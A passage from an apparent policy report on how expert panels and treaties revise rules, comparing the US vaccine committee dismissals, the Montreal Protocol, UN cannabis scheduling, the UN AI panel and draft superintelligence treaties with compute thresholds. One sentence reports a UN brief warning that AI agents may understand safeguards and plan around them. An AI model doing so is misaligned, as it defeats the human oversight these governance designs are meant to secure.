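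On the day of the dismissals, the department also objected that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. This argument has some democratic force, because an outgoing government had filled most of the seats in its last year. It also makes it fairly plain that the dismissals were meant to give the new administration a majority, because a secretary worried only about conflicts of interest would have had little reason to count how many seats each president had filled.

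### What the court could and couldn't repair

The academy and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026, forty weeks after the dismissals, Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. The order is preliminary, meaning he found the medical groups likely to win but had not yet decided the case.

The judge suspended the January schedule because O'Neill had acted without the committee, whose involvement Congress had required. The government's lawyer had argued that courts could not review any CDC advice, even advice to catch measles.

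The appointments fell under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced". Murphy compared the members' published biographies with the committee's charter, the document that sets out its purpose and the expertise its members need. On the most generous reading, only six of the 15 had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a cardiologist and a professor of operations management. He accepted that many were experts, but in fields other than the committee's.

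One of the suspended members, Retsef Levi, objected that a judge isn't qualified to assess scientists' qualifications, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. But Murphy took his standard from the committee's own charter, which weakens the objection. The government's evidence consisted of summaries from the committee's website. Siri complains that the government's lawyers never filed the members' full records, so the finding may reflect a poor defence as much as the members' qualifications.

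Another suspended member, Robert Malone, has a better argument. Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, point out that in 2021 President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency replaced the members of two of its scientific panels, and that a court rejected a claim that the new panels were unbalanced. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the same panels in 2025. Replacing a whole panel after an election is therefore neither new nor, in itself, illegal. Murphy's order is consistent with that, since he objected to how Kennedy had chosen the new members and did not reinstate the old ones.

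As a result, the old schedule returned but the committee had too few members to meet. Three weeks later the department rewrote the charter. The earlier version had required expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and Murphy had relied on that wording. According to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), the new one also accepted other backgrounds, including toxicology, health economics and "recovery from serious vaccine injuries". The department then discovered that it had given notice of the renewal incorrectly. The charter had lapsed, as Demasi (2026) reported in *ACIP to be rebuilt ahead of key vaccine deadlines*, and the committee had to be established again. Another version, described in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, asks only that members "collectively represent a balanced range" of relevant expertise.

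The government appealed against the suspension of the 13 members but accepted, for now, the suspension of the schedule and the votes. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals judges seemed unconvinced by part of Murphy's reasoning. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) quotes the chief judge, David Barron, who found it "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The government's lawyer said any new committee would end up back in court, but Siri points out that Kennedy could have appointed one at any time.

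On 30 October the department invited nominations, due by 31 December. In mid-November the appeal was still undecided, and Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* gave the next meeting as 24–26 February 2027. If that meeting goes ahead, the committee will have gone more than 14 months without one. A similar gap would be a problem for an AI panel. If only the panel could propose changing a compute threshold, the threshold would stay the same while algorithms improved.

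### Why appointment is faster than lobbying

An official who appoints a panel can choose people who already agree. Kennedy replaced the committee's members without persuading any of them. Lobbyists, by contrast, have to change members' minds, and a company would have needed nine of the old committee's 17 votes to win. Most of the 17 had no financial tie to the company, and all of them had reputations to protect.

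Members' fixed, overlapping terms of up to four years normally slow this down. If the terms had been evenly spread, about four seats would have opened each year, and a new secretary would have needed a little over two years to fill nine. Because so many terms had begun in 2024, the actual wait would have lasted until 2028. Kennedy shortened it to two days by dismissing every member.

AI developers could use the same shortcut. A developer that wants a higher compute threshold may find it easier to persuade one minister than a majority of a scientific panel, and the minister can then replace the panel. But the vaccine committee shows that an official can do this without industry support, since manufacturers stood to lose from a shorter schedule. Kennedy presented the dismissals as a way to end capture by companies, but they left the committee much more dependent on a politician.

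An official can also change a panel's task. In July 2026 the health department revised the objectives of a separate body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee. Drug Topics (2026) reports that they now include alternatives for unvaccinated people, such as lifestyle measures, dietary supplements and existing drugs prescribed for new uses. Similarly, an official could instruct an AI panel to study the economic benefits of frontier models and leave out their risks. The same members could still give honest answers, but only to a narrower question.

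### Protections and what they cost

Staggered terms did little to protect the vaccine committee because the secretary could dismiss members before their terms ended. Such terms work only if dismissal is also limited. Even then, voters who elect a government to change a policy may have to wait years before its appointees form a majority. A rule that no president may fill more than a quarter of the seats in one year would at least stop an outgoing administration from packing the panel.

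A rule allowing dismissal only for cause would have required Kennedy to prove his charge against each member he removed. If a member had hidden payments from a manufacturer, he could have removed that person and kept the others. The drawback is that elected politicians could not dismiss a panel that was wrong or out of touch if none of its members had misbehaved.

American law makes this protection hard to combine with real power. *Trump v. Slaughter* largely rules it out for bodies that issue binding rules. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld another health panel, whose recommendations insurers must also cover, partly because the secretary could dismiss its members at will and block their recommendations. The more legal force Congress gives to a panel's advice, the stronger the argument that a politician must be able to remove its members. This put the medical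 groups in an awkward position, because they were defending the committee's influence, but the law that protected its balance applies to advisory bodies. The government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) quotes them as telling the court that the committee "remains a primarily advisory body".

Dividing the appointments among several officials would have limited what any one of them could do. Suppose the secretary chose six of the 17 members, House leaders six and Senate leaders five, and each could dismiss only their own appointees. The secretary could then have replaced six people overnight, three short of a majority. But Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2025, so the secretary and the congressional leaders might have acted together. Reserving some seats for the minority party's leaders to fill would reduce that risk. However, dividing the appointments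 would make it harder for voters to know whom to blame for bad advice, and one side could weaken the panel by leaving its seats empty.

Publishing dissent seems to have smaller drawbacks than the other protections. It may tempt members to play to an audience, and a visibly divided panel may lose some public trust. Three members publicly voted against the hepatitis B decision, and the CDC adopted it anyway. But a written minority opinion gives doctors, state officials and judges something to rely on when they doubt the majority.

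The balance requirement was the most effective protection because Congress had put it in a statute. Kennedy could loosen the charter's definition of expertise within weeks of losing in court, but he couldn't remove the words "fairly balanced" from the law. Detailed statutory qualifications would be firmer still, although they could go out of date. A list of relevant AI expertise drawn up in 2015 would probably have left out large language models.

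### How exposed AI panels are

AI advisory panels have few of these protections. The Commission appointed all 60 members of the EU's Scientific Panel at about the same time, for renewable two-year terms, so in 2028 it could replace most of them without dismissing anyone.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is better protected from any single government than the US vaccine committee is. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years, so a president who dislikes a finding can't dismiss them. The drawback is that the panel is distant from any electorate, but that matters less while it can only advise.

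American panels are the most exposed to dismissal by those who appoint them. On President Trump's first day in office in January 2025, his administration ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board created the year before. California's SB 1047 would have let each appointing authority dismiss its own board members at any time.

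A federal AI panel would at least have to meet the same balance requirement as the vaccine committee, unless Congress exempted it. How much protection that requirement gives depends partly on the appeals court. If it rules that courts may not suspend the members of an unbalanced panel, people harmed by the panel's advice would have to challenge each decision based on it separately, while the panel continued to meet.

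## Ozone and drug control treaties: scientists advise and governments vote

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could remake the US vaccine committee in two days because he alone appointed its members. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the United Nations drug conventions instead divide decisions among dozens of governments. Under both, scientists assess the evidence and governments then vote, and the result can bind a country that voted against it. Governments have repeatedly used the ozone procedure to tighten limits since 1990. When experts recommended looser controls on cannabis, governments took almost two years to vote and then accepted one of several proposals.

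### How governments change the ozone limits

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) caps how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. At least every four years, the countries that have joined must assess whether the caps are still right. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts in science, the environment, technology and economics and choose the members. The panels report to the countries but can't change a cap.

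Governments can then change the rules by one of two routes. An *adjustment* alters the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical already on the list:

1. All parties receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries.
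4. The decision binds every party, normally six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. No parliament has to ratify it.

Adding a chemical to the list takes an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Suppose 150 countries vote on an adjustment, 110 of them developing and 40 industrial. It needs 100 votes, or two-thirds. The developing countries could supply those alone, but they would still need 21 industrial countries to agree. Even if all 40 industrial countries agreed, they would need at least 60 developing ones. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority instead had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. That favoured the rich countries, which used most of them. The UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)* contains the clause that replaced this test with the double majority.

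A government that loses a vote on an adjustment can't opt out of it. It can leave the Protocol, but the remaining parties must then refuse to trade in the listed chemicals with it. As far as is generally known, no adjustment has ever come to a vote, since the parties have always reached consensus. The voting rule probably encourages agreement, because a country that holds out knows the others can go ahead without it.

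The parties have made seven sets of adjustments and five amendments:

| Meeting | Main adjustment | Main amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | End of CFCs by 2000 instead of a 50% cut | More chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride; a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End of CFCs by 1996 | HCFCs (a milder substitute for CFCs) and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
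| Vienna, December 1995 | End date for methyl bromide | None |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Earlier end date for methyl bromide | Licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Limits on production for developing countries' basic needs | Another chemical, bromochloromethane |
| Montreal, September 2007 | End of HCFCs ten years sooner | None |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None | HFCs |
| Quito, November 2018 | Small exemptions for HCFCs | None |

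(The CFC dates are for industrial countries. Developing countries got ten more years for most chemicals.)

The London meeting used both routes at once, which allows a fair comparison of their speed. The adjustments took effect for every party on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed ratification, so it did not take effect until August 1992, and then only for the countries that had ratified it.

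An adjustment can also loosen a cap. The 2018 exemptions let countries keep using small amounts of HCFCs for a few purposes, such as making rocket engines and treating burns. The parties can therefore correct a cap that is too strict or too loose, unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, who could only raise the compute threshold.

An adjustment binds states, but it applies to chemical manufacturers only through national law. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule when the treaty's parties speed up theirs, so Congress accepted faster cuts in advance. But in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one of the parties' decisions, on exemptions for methyl bromide, partly because enforcing it would have meant that Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body. An AI treaty with a similar fast route for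 revising its rules would need a clause like the Clean Air Act's in each country's law.

### The Kigali Amendment

Refrigerator makers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, a few governments proposed bringing them under the Protocol. The parties agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. The United States did not ratify it until 2022.

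Ratification explains only part of this delay, because seven of the ten years passed before the parties agreed on a text to ratify. They had to decide whether a treaty about ozone should also deal with climate, and who would pay for new cooling equipment in hot, poor countries. The agreement has two schedules for developing countries. Most must freeze their use of HFCs in 2024 and cut it by 80% by 2045. A second group can wait until 2028 to freeze its use and until 2047 to complete a cut of 85%. Countries with very high temperatures can also get an exemption. An expert panel could have calculated the warming that each schedule would cause, but the parties could find out only by bargaining which one India or Saudi Arabia would accept.

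The Kigali Amendment is a poor argument for letting a quick vote decide everything, because it extended the treaty's purpose. A government bound to a new purpose by other countries' votes could fairly have complained. The parties also need the slow amendment process only once for each group of chemicals. Now that HFCs are on the list, they can change the HFC schedule by adjustment.

Many treaties have no working equivalent of the fast route. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, notes that states have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and instead adapt it by consensus at conferences held every five years.

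### The cannabis recommendations

The UN's 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs sorts drugs into schedules, which determine how strictly countries must control them. Experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) review a drug's harms and medical uses, and the WHO recommends a schedule. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, accepts or rejects the recommendation by a simple majority of those voting, but it can't put the drug in a schedule of its own choosing. Its decision binds all parties to the convention without ratification.

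Cannabis was in both Schedule I, which requires strict control, and Schedule IV, which marks out Schedule I drugs that are especially dangerous and have little medical value. According to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*, it had been in Schedule IV, alongside heroin, for 59 years. No international scientific review had supported that placement. WHO's expert committee completed a review in 2018. Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation Removing Cannabis from List* reported that the committee found that cannabis was not particularly liable to cause harm comparable to that of the other Schedule IV drugs and that some preparations had shown therapeutic potential.

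The WHO sent its recommendations to the UN in early 2019. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed the vote that spring and again in March 2020. In *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2020), the Commission said that the recommendations were complex and that it wanted time to clarify their consequences and the reasoning behind them. That is a respectable reason, because governments have to enforce whatever they approve. But *UN Panorama* (2020), by Transform, a group that campaigns for drug law reform, describes the two years as a "fractious debate", which suggests that the need for clarification was not the only reason for the delay.

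On 2 December 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV. The roll call in its *Commission on Narcotic Drugs decisions taken at its reconvened sixty-third session* (2021) lists Canada, Germany, India and Mexico among those in favour. Russia and China voted against. Under the ozone treaty's two-thirds rule, the proposal would have needed 35 of the 52 votes cast and would have failed by eight.

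None of the other recommendations passed:

- The WHO wanted to remove extracts and tinctures of cannabis from Schedule I, since some extracts don't intoxicate anyone. A narrow majority refused.
- Tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, comes under a separate 1971 convention. The WHO wanted to move it into the 1961 one, so that one treaty would cover the plant and its active ingredient. The Commission rejected the first step, and the steps that depended on it fell away.
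- The WHO proposed a footnote making clear that international controls don't apply to preparations of cannabidiol (CBD), which does not intoxicate, if they contain no more than 0.2% THC. This lost heavily, and most of the governments that had voted for the Schedule IV change did not support it.

The footnote failed partly because of the procedure. A government that agreed CBD should be free of controls but disliked the wording or the 0.2% figure could not propose a change, such as 0.3%. It could only vote no and hope that the WHO tried again. The ozone parties can bargain over the figures, and did so at most of their meetings.

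The change that passed was small. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so governments still have to restrict it to medical and scientific use. Transform complained in its statement that cannabis still shares a category with heroin and cocaine. The main practical gain is easier medical research, which was the WHO's stated aim, according to DW's *UN drug agency votes to loosen control on cannabis* (2020).

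### Why governments used one procedure more readily

A cannabis proposal needed only a simple majority, whereas an ozone adjustment needs two-thirds and a majority in each group of countries, so the voting rules don't explain the difference. The drug procedure can also be quick. In November 2017 WHO's experts recommended strict controls on carfentanil, an opioid far stronger than heroin, and the Commission agreed four months later, in March 2018. Governments agreed about the aim for carfentanil but not for cannabis, which took almost two years even though the same kind of experts advised the same body.

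The ozone treaty's preamble makes eliminating ozone-depleting chemicals the "ultimate objective", so the parties mostly had to decide at their meetings how fast to do it. The drug conventions also have an agreed aim, to prevent abuse while keeping drugs available for medicine, but it gives little guidance on a drug as widely used for pleasure as cannabis. Some governments regard cannabis as a moderate health risk, and others see any relaxation of controls as a surrender. WHO's scientists could not resolve this disagreement in the Commission, because it wasn't about the medical questions they could answer.

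It also helped that the harm from CFCs was measurable. Each chemical in the ozone treaty has an *ozone-depleting potential*, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of a standard CFC, whose value is 1. Halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a value of 10, and the common refrigerant HCFC-22 has a value of 0.055. A country that uses 100 tonnes of each counts 1,000 tonnes for the halon and 5.5 for the refrigerant. The parties can adjust these values when the science improves. Drug experts have no common unit, so they have to weigh addiction, accidents and pain relief against one another, and two honest experts may weigh them differently.

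*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives to the chemicals, and money and technology for developing countries. Under the treaty, industrial countries pay into a fund that covers the agreed extra costs of developing countries, so some governments that voted to tighten a cap were also voting for a subsidy. A developing country that can't comply because the help didn't arrive can pause the proceedings against it by saying so.

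Industry also came to accept controls. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had resisted them, but in 1986 it accepted international limits and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes, which cost more and would be easier to sell if a treaty stopped competitors from selling cheap CFCs. Industry's support owed more to luck than to good design. The procedure has few defences against an industry that opposes the cuts and has influence with several governments, though it has not needed them much.

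Another difference is that most ozone adjustments tightened a rule, while the cannabis vote loosened one. Governments that had already accepted some ozone cuts were asked for more, whereas any government that supported the cannabis change could be accused of being soft on drugs. AI regulators may need to do both, since a compute threshold may need to rise for one purpose and fall for another. A procedure that has worked well for tightening rules may work less well when experts conclude that a rule is too strict.

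### The UN scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the resolution without a vote (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, whose 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). A July 2025 draft of the terms limited both bodies to non-military AI (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025).

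The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to economics, security and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) summarises the panel's view that governments need evidence before they regulate, but may have no time left to act if they wait for firm evidence. A fuller report is due in 2027.

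Five days later the panel presented its findings to delegations from 163 countries at the first Dialogue, in Geneva. The delegations could not adopt a rule there. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum whose outputs are summaries by its co-chairs and contributions to other UN processes. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the 18-page summary published in September 2026 recorded continuing disagreement among governments about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is meant to produce "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027.

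No government has to respond to the AI panel's findings, whereas the ozone and drug treaties require a response to their expert bodies. The ozone parties must review their caps after the expert panels report. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can delay a WHO recommendation but must eventually deal with it. There is also no international limit on AI for the AI panel to find outdated. The EU's Scientific Panel can at least send the European Commission a formal alert about a particular model.

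The panel can work much faster than the ozone panels, though, which follow a four-year cycle. In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, it published a brief on the incident, warning that safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. On the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed to the declaration's call to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold, but a body that could act on the panel's findings was still only an idea.

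The AI panel's breadth may also draw it into political disputes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such scientific bodies need both political relevance and freedom from political influence, and decline if they lose that balance. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the panel calls its work non-political while addressing political questions, such as what counts as an opportunity or a risk. The ozone panels had less of this problem because governments had already told them what counted as harm. The AI panel must choose what to emphasize before governments have agreed on an aim, so critics can always call its choices political, sometimes correctly.

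### An ozone-style rule for AI

Suppose governments agreed on a treaty with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and copied the ozone procedure for changing it. A scientific panel would assess the threshold every four years, and governments could then adjust it by a double majority. New duties, such as a ban on some kind of training, would need an amendment.

The ozone timetable would be too slow for AI. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train at one assessment could be matched with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the next, four years later. Governments could meet every year, as the ozone parties do, and ask for assessments more often, but a change would still require six months' notice and another six months to take effect. In that year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2.8. An AI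 version would need shorter periods, or a threshold that falls on a set schedule unless governments vote to stop it.

AI also has no equivalent of ozone-depleting potential. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards hold, and nobody can yet express the difference as one number that 160 governments would accept. The ozone comparison is still a good argument for starting an AI treaty early, with a small set of duties and an easy way to add to them. Governments signed the Protocol before scientists had established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They agreed on a modest cut as a precaution and tightened it when the evidence came in. This precedent partly addresses the panel's worry about waiting for clear evidence, but it depends on having time to react after the first evidence of serious harm. CFCs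 do their damage over decades, and the ozone layer is now recovering, whereas an AI system that helped somebody start a pandemic might give much less warning.

Whether AI has substitutes depends on what the treaty restricts. If it requires tests before release, a developer can comply and still sell its product. If it forbids models above some level of ability, there may be no substitute, and countries that comply would give up whatever benefits those models offered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI moves faster than the environmental problems governments have dealt with, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition between countries.

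The double majority would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. It works for ozone because each group contains dozens of countries, so no single one can block a decision. The natural groups for AI would be the countries that train the most advanced models and everyone else. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes, in its account of the panel's findings, that most AI systems come from the United States and China. In a group of two, a majority requires both, so each would have a veto. A test based on share of compute, modeled on the 1987 test based on consumption, would have much the same result.

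Governments could widen the first group until neither country could block a change alone. Either might then be outvoted on a technology it considers vital to its security, and could leave. A threat to cut off trade, like the ozone treaty's, would deter it less, since the other members would depend on its models and chips more than it depended on theirs. The Center on International Cooperation sees a milder form of this problem in the Dialogue, arguing in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country makes the forum legitimate but agreement harder. An AI treaty could have a legitimate voting rule that the two most important countries reject, or a rule they accept because either can block any change.

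## Draft treaties on superintelligence: emergency powers and vetoes

An AI treaty modelled on the ozone rules could let other countries outvote the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that gives each of them a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted the proposal, and MIRI concedes that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The draft sets out fairly detailed rules for revising the treaty, including what happens when waiting for a vote would be dangerous.

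Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller ones need none. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of finished models, mainly to stop people from upgrading the 50 to 100 models that had already passed the main limit by mid-2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, must keep it in a facility open to inspectors. The drafters call these numbers guesses and set them low on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the main limit. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same figures.

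### Who may change what

The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus. Below it is an expert body, the Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General the Council appoints for four years and may reappoint once. They share the revision power as follows:

| Change | Who makes it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold or technical definition, in the ordinary way | Technical Body, through the Director-General | Either Council member may veto it |
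| A compute threshold, the 16-chip limit or the boundary of banned research, when delay is a security risk | Director-General, at once | Lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves |
| An exemption for a type of training that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical AI, even above 10²⁴ FLOP | Technical Body | Either Council member may veto it |
| The articles themselves | Council, by consensus | Other countries may only make recommendations |

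The Technical Body could also test any model trained within the limits and would use the results to judge whether the limits need revising. It would then draft any change itself, whereas the EU's Scientific Panel can only send the Commission an alert.

Their widest power is over research. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. A division of the Technical Body, with a representative from each country, sorts this work into controlled research, which scientists may do under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. The division can also change the categories. A doctoral student's thesis topic could therefore become prohibited from one day to the next, and her own government would have to penalise her if she continued.

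The drafters dislike restricting research but think the compute limits would fail without it. The compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. After five years, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow abilities that take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the research ban cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.2 (an illustrative figure), the same limit would allow only abilities that take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. If it worked, the research ban would do more than any voting rule to keep the limit up to date.

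### The thirty-day power

Suppose tests on 1 March show that a new method needs only a tenth of the usual compute. That day the Director-General lowers the threshold for the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and the threshold for monitoring from 10²² to 10²¹. A company halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP has to stop. If the United States and China both agree by 31 March, the new thresholds stay. If either refuses, the old thresholds return and the company can resume its run.

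No other holder of revision power in the cases so far can tighten a general threshold in a day. But the clause has several weak points:

- An urgent change needs the Council's approval to survive, while an ordinary one seems to stand unless somebody vetoes it. A government that wants an urgent change to fail can therefore simply not reply. A shrewd Director-General would start the ordinary procedure on the same day.
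- Another clause gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions in general. The draft doesn't make clear whether a member could use it on the second day of an emergency, which would leave little of the power.
- Nothing stops the Director-General from issuing a slightly different emergency change on day 31. The Council can recall a Director-General who abuses the power, but recall presumably needs consensus too, so one friendly government is enough protection.
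- The clause covers any change for which "inaction poses a security risk", in either direction. A government under cyberattack might argue that it urgently needs a larger defensive model.

Lower limits also take effect on paper sooner than in practice. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, but if the monitoring threshold were lowered to 10²¹, inspectors would have to approve runs that take less than a day. Lowering the chip limit from 16 to 8, which the drafters think may become necessary, would be even harder to enforce. They expect the initial search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take until the second year, and smaller clusters are easier to hide.

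### A yearly conference with no voting rule

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ban above 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10²¹. The countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as algorithms improved, but the draft has no voting rule or amendment clause. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. After a disputed conference, some countries might be bound by a limit of 10²³ and others by 10²⁴, and developers could build in the countries with the higher limit.

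The countries would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would then take over adjusting both thresholds. It could lift the ban altogether if it had "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely. The agency would also research how to control such systems, so its scientists would be judging whether their own work had succeeded. No government would have to agree with them. MIRI's draft has the opposite problem, because two governments could lift the ban without any scientist's consent.

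The cap in Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit operations, a precise but slow kind of arithmetic, although developers were already training large models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Read literally, it would miss most of their work. A sensible court or agency might count two 16-bit operations as one, but that would double the number of operations allowed. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting each run's operations both as performed and after conversion to 16-bit operations, then using the higher total. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations converts to 0.75 × 10²⁴, so the unconverted count applies and the run is illegal. The next change in chip design may still require a new definition, and only MIRI's draft specifies who would write it.

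MIRI has also published a more conventional draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article III, a conference of all the member countries elects the Executive Council and adopts changes to the annexes, which usually contain a treaty's technical details. The conference can act only on the Council's recommendation, so a small country could vote on a new threshold but couldn't put one on the agenda.

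### The arithmetic of several keys

These designs require several parties to agree to a change. In MIRI's draft, the Director-General must propose any ordinary change to a threshold, and either the United States or China can veto it. Requiring more parties to agree is meant to stop bad changes, but it also stops good ones.

Suppose three keyholders decide independently, and each approves a harmful change with probability 0.2 and a good one with probability 0.9. If each approves a change with probability p, all three approve it with probability p³, and at least two approve it with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. All three therefore approve a harmful change with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The last column of the table assumes that, a tenth of the time, a single interest that wants the harmful change controls every keyholder.

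| Approval needed from | Good changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass with common control a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder, with no others | 90% | 20% | 28% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 11% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% | 19% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 49% | 54% |

For a one-time request, requiring two of three keyholders to approve a change looks best, since it passes more good changes than a single keyholder would and half as many harmful ones. But lobbyists can repeat their requests. If a company asks for the same harmful change every year for ten years, and the keyholders decide afresh each time, its chance of succeeding at least once is 67% under two of three and about 8% under unanimity.

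The last column matters more than the exact probabilities. With common control a tenth of the time, 11% of harmful changes pass under unanimity, about thirteen times as many as before, and nearly all of them because of the shared control. Adding a fourth or fifth key would hardly help if the same interest held it, so making keyholders independent is a better use of effort than adding more of them.

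The US and Chinese governments can have a shared interest in raising the limit, even though they appear independent because no company is likely to control both and each would like to catch the other in wrongdoing. If both economies were in recession, or the limit was holding back both governments' military programmes, each might welcome a higher number. The Director-General would then add little as a third check, because the two governments can replace the Director-General when they agree, so the office is independent only while they disagree.

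### Vetoes and a limit that weakens by itself

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a policy can change. His central result is that adding a veto player never makes change easier. A change passes only if every veto player prefers it to the existing policy, so a new veto player either rules out some options or leaves the options unchanged. A new player rules out the most options when its views are far from everyone else's.

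Thresholds illustrate this well. Here, 24 stands for 10²⁴, 23 for 10²³ and so on. Suppose the limit is 24, and each government likes a limit less the further it is above or below that government's ideal.

- Government A's ideal is 23, so it prefers anything between 22 and 24 to the present limit.
- Government B's ideal is 23.6, so it prefers anything between 23.2 and 24. A and B can therefore agree on any limit in that range.
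- If government C joins with an ideal of 23.4, nothing changes, because C would accept everything that A and B could agree on.
- If C's ideal is 24.2 instead, it accepts only limits above 24, and no change can pass at all.

For many policies this is tolerable, because a blocked change leaves in place a rule that somebody once thought sensible. But a compute limit weakens even if its wording stays the same. When methods improve threefold each year, a limit of 24 effectively rises by about 0.48 a year. After five months it is as permissive as a limit of 24.2 was at signing, which is what C wanted. From then on C will also vote to tighten the limit, but at first only by enough to keep its effect close to 24.2. Under unanimity, then, the limit tends to drift towards the most permissive member's ideal.

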